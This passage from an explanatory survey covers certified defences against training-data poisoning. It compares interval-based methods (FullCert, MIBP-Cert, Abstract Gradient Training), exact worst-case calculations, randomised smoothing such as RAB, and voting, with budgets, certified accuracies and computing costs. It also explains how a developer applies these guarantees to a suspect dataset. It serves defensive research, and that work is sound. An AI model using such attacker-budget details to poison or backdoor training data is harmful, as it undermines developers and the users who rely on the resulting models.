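Sosnin and colleagues tested the largest image budget, using retinal scans. They took a network they had trained to resist small input changes and retrained only its final part on batches of 6,000 scans. With about 500 altered scans per batch and an ε of 0.02, or 5 steps out of 255, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the network before retraining. Beyond this point, the developer would have had a better guarantee without using the suspect scans. The whole calculation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

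*FullCert* also covers small changes to the test input, and its attacker can alter every training sample. Starting from an untrained network, it certified 60% accuracy at telling handwritten 1s from 7s, where guessing gives 50%. The ε was 0.0001, which on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 is about a fortieth of the gap between adjacent 8-bit values, so saving the images as ordinary 8-bit files would remove such changes.

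*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) is a more precise successor to *FullCert* by the same researchers. It calculates the exact range of each parameter after one training step, then uses these ranges as the starting point for the next. It tracks which gradient goes with which parameter value within each step, so the ranges can shrink. The table gives certified accuracy when the attacker can alter every training sample. Two-Moons is an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking half-circles.

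| Dataset | Features | ε | *FullCert* | *MIBP-Cert* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 2 | 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Two-Moons | 2 | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris flowers, two species | 4 | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| Iris flowers, two species | 4 | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

The budgets for the Iris data are in standard deviations, so a budget of 0.1 corresponds to the $1,400 change in income from the lender's table. But with 30 features instead of four, only about half of the test cases are certified, even at a tenth of that budget.

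Lorenz and colleagues can also model changes that are plausible for a particular dataset. In a health survey of 714 people over 50, they allowed for respondents having rated their mental health one level too high, and still proved that 91.5% of predictions would stay the same. The model was only 56.3% accurate to begin with, so many of these stable predictions were wrong.

The computing time for exact calculations grows quickly. In November 2025, *Abstract Gradient Training* compared several methods on 128 artificial samples, one of which might have had the wrong label. Simple intervals took 2.2 seconds to compute and had a combined width of 339.7 across the model's ten parameters. An exact calculation over all the training steps together took 54 minutes and reduced the width to 15.3.

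In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues published the first method that finds the exact worst case for a whole training run and the test that follows. Their formula covers small feature changes, but their three experiments tested changed labels, changed regression targets and arbitrary replacement. The experiments used linear models and 80 to 320 training samples. The method could find the exact worst case for up to five changed labels with 100 samples and a one-hour limit. Simpler methods could not guarantee any accuracy on these datasets.

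None of these results comes close to covering a typical image attack. In such an attack, the attacker can change each of the 3,072 features in 500 pictures by up to 8 steps out of 255, or 0.031, and the developer trains a deep network from scratch. The retinal test came closest in the size of the changes, but it kept most of the network fixed.

Sosnin and colleagues used handwritten digits to compare their interval calculation with voting, and in their tests it never gave a stronger guarantee than voting did. But voting required training 3,000 models, which they estimate took 20 hours, while the interval calculation took seconds. The comparison covered only changed labels, so it does not show which method is better against small feature changes.

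### Adding noise to the whole training set

Randomised smoothing also limits the damage from small changes. *RAB* (Weber et al., 2020) trains many models, each on a copy of the training set with different random noise added, and combines their predictions by vote. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes, noisy copies of the altered dataset look much like noisy copies of the original, so the vote cannot change much.

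With bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ, the prediction is safe if

total change < (σ ÷ 2) × (z₁ − z₂)

z₁ and z₂ are the vote shares of the two leading classes, converted into standard deviations, so a share of 99% becomes 2.33 and a share of 1% becomes −2.33. The total change is the Euclidean distance between the two datasets, counting every feature of every sample.

This last detail makes the guarantee very weak for large datasets. Changing every value in one CIFAR-10 picture by 8 steps moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 1.7, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If 99% of the models agreed, certifying this change would still need noise with a standard deviation of about 0.75, three times that of the pixel values themselves. Changing 500 pictures this way moves the dataset by √500 × 1.7, or about 39, and would need a standard deviation of about 17. Models trained on such noisy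 images would learn almost nothing, so they would not agree.

Levine and Feizi report that the largest certificate of this kind for 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s was "2 pixels" over the entire training set. If this means a distance of 2 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it covers changing each pixel by 8 steps in about five images. For deep networks, the guarantee is also only probabilistic because the developer estimates the vote shares from a limited number of models. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) likewise found that this approach is possible in theory but has limited effectiveness.

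### Using a guarantee on a suspect dataset

A developer usually has only the suspect dataset, not the original. The guarantees still work, because undoing a permitted change is also a permitted change. If no permitted change to the suspect data would alter a prediction, a model trained on the original data would have made the same prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, but not because of the tampering.

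The proof applies to a particular way of training. The interval and exact methods assume fixed random starting values and a fixed order of samples, so a developer who retrains with either one changed needs a new proof. In the voting method, training each model on the same data must always give the same result.

The developer also has to decide how many samples an attacker could have altered, or by how much, and cannot determine either number from the data. Access records may provide an estimate. For example, if one supplier provided 300 of a dataset's 60,000 samples and nobody else could have tampered with the dataset, the guarantee has to cover 300 altered samples. Voting with 3,000 models covers 254 altered samples for half of the MNIST test images.
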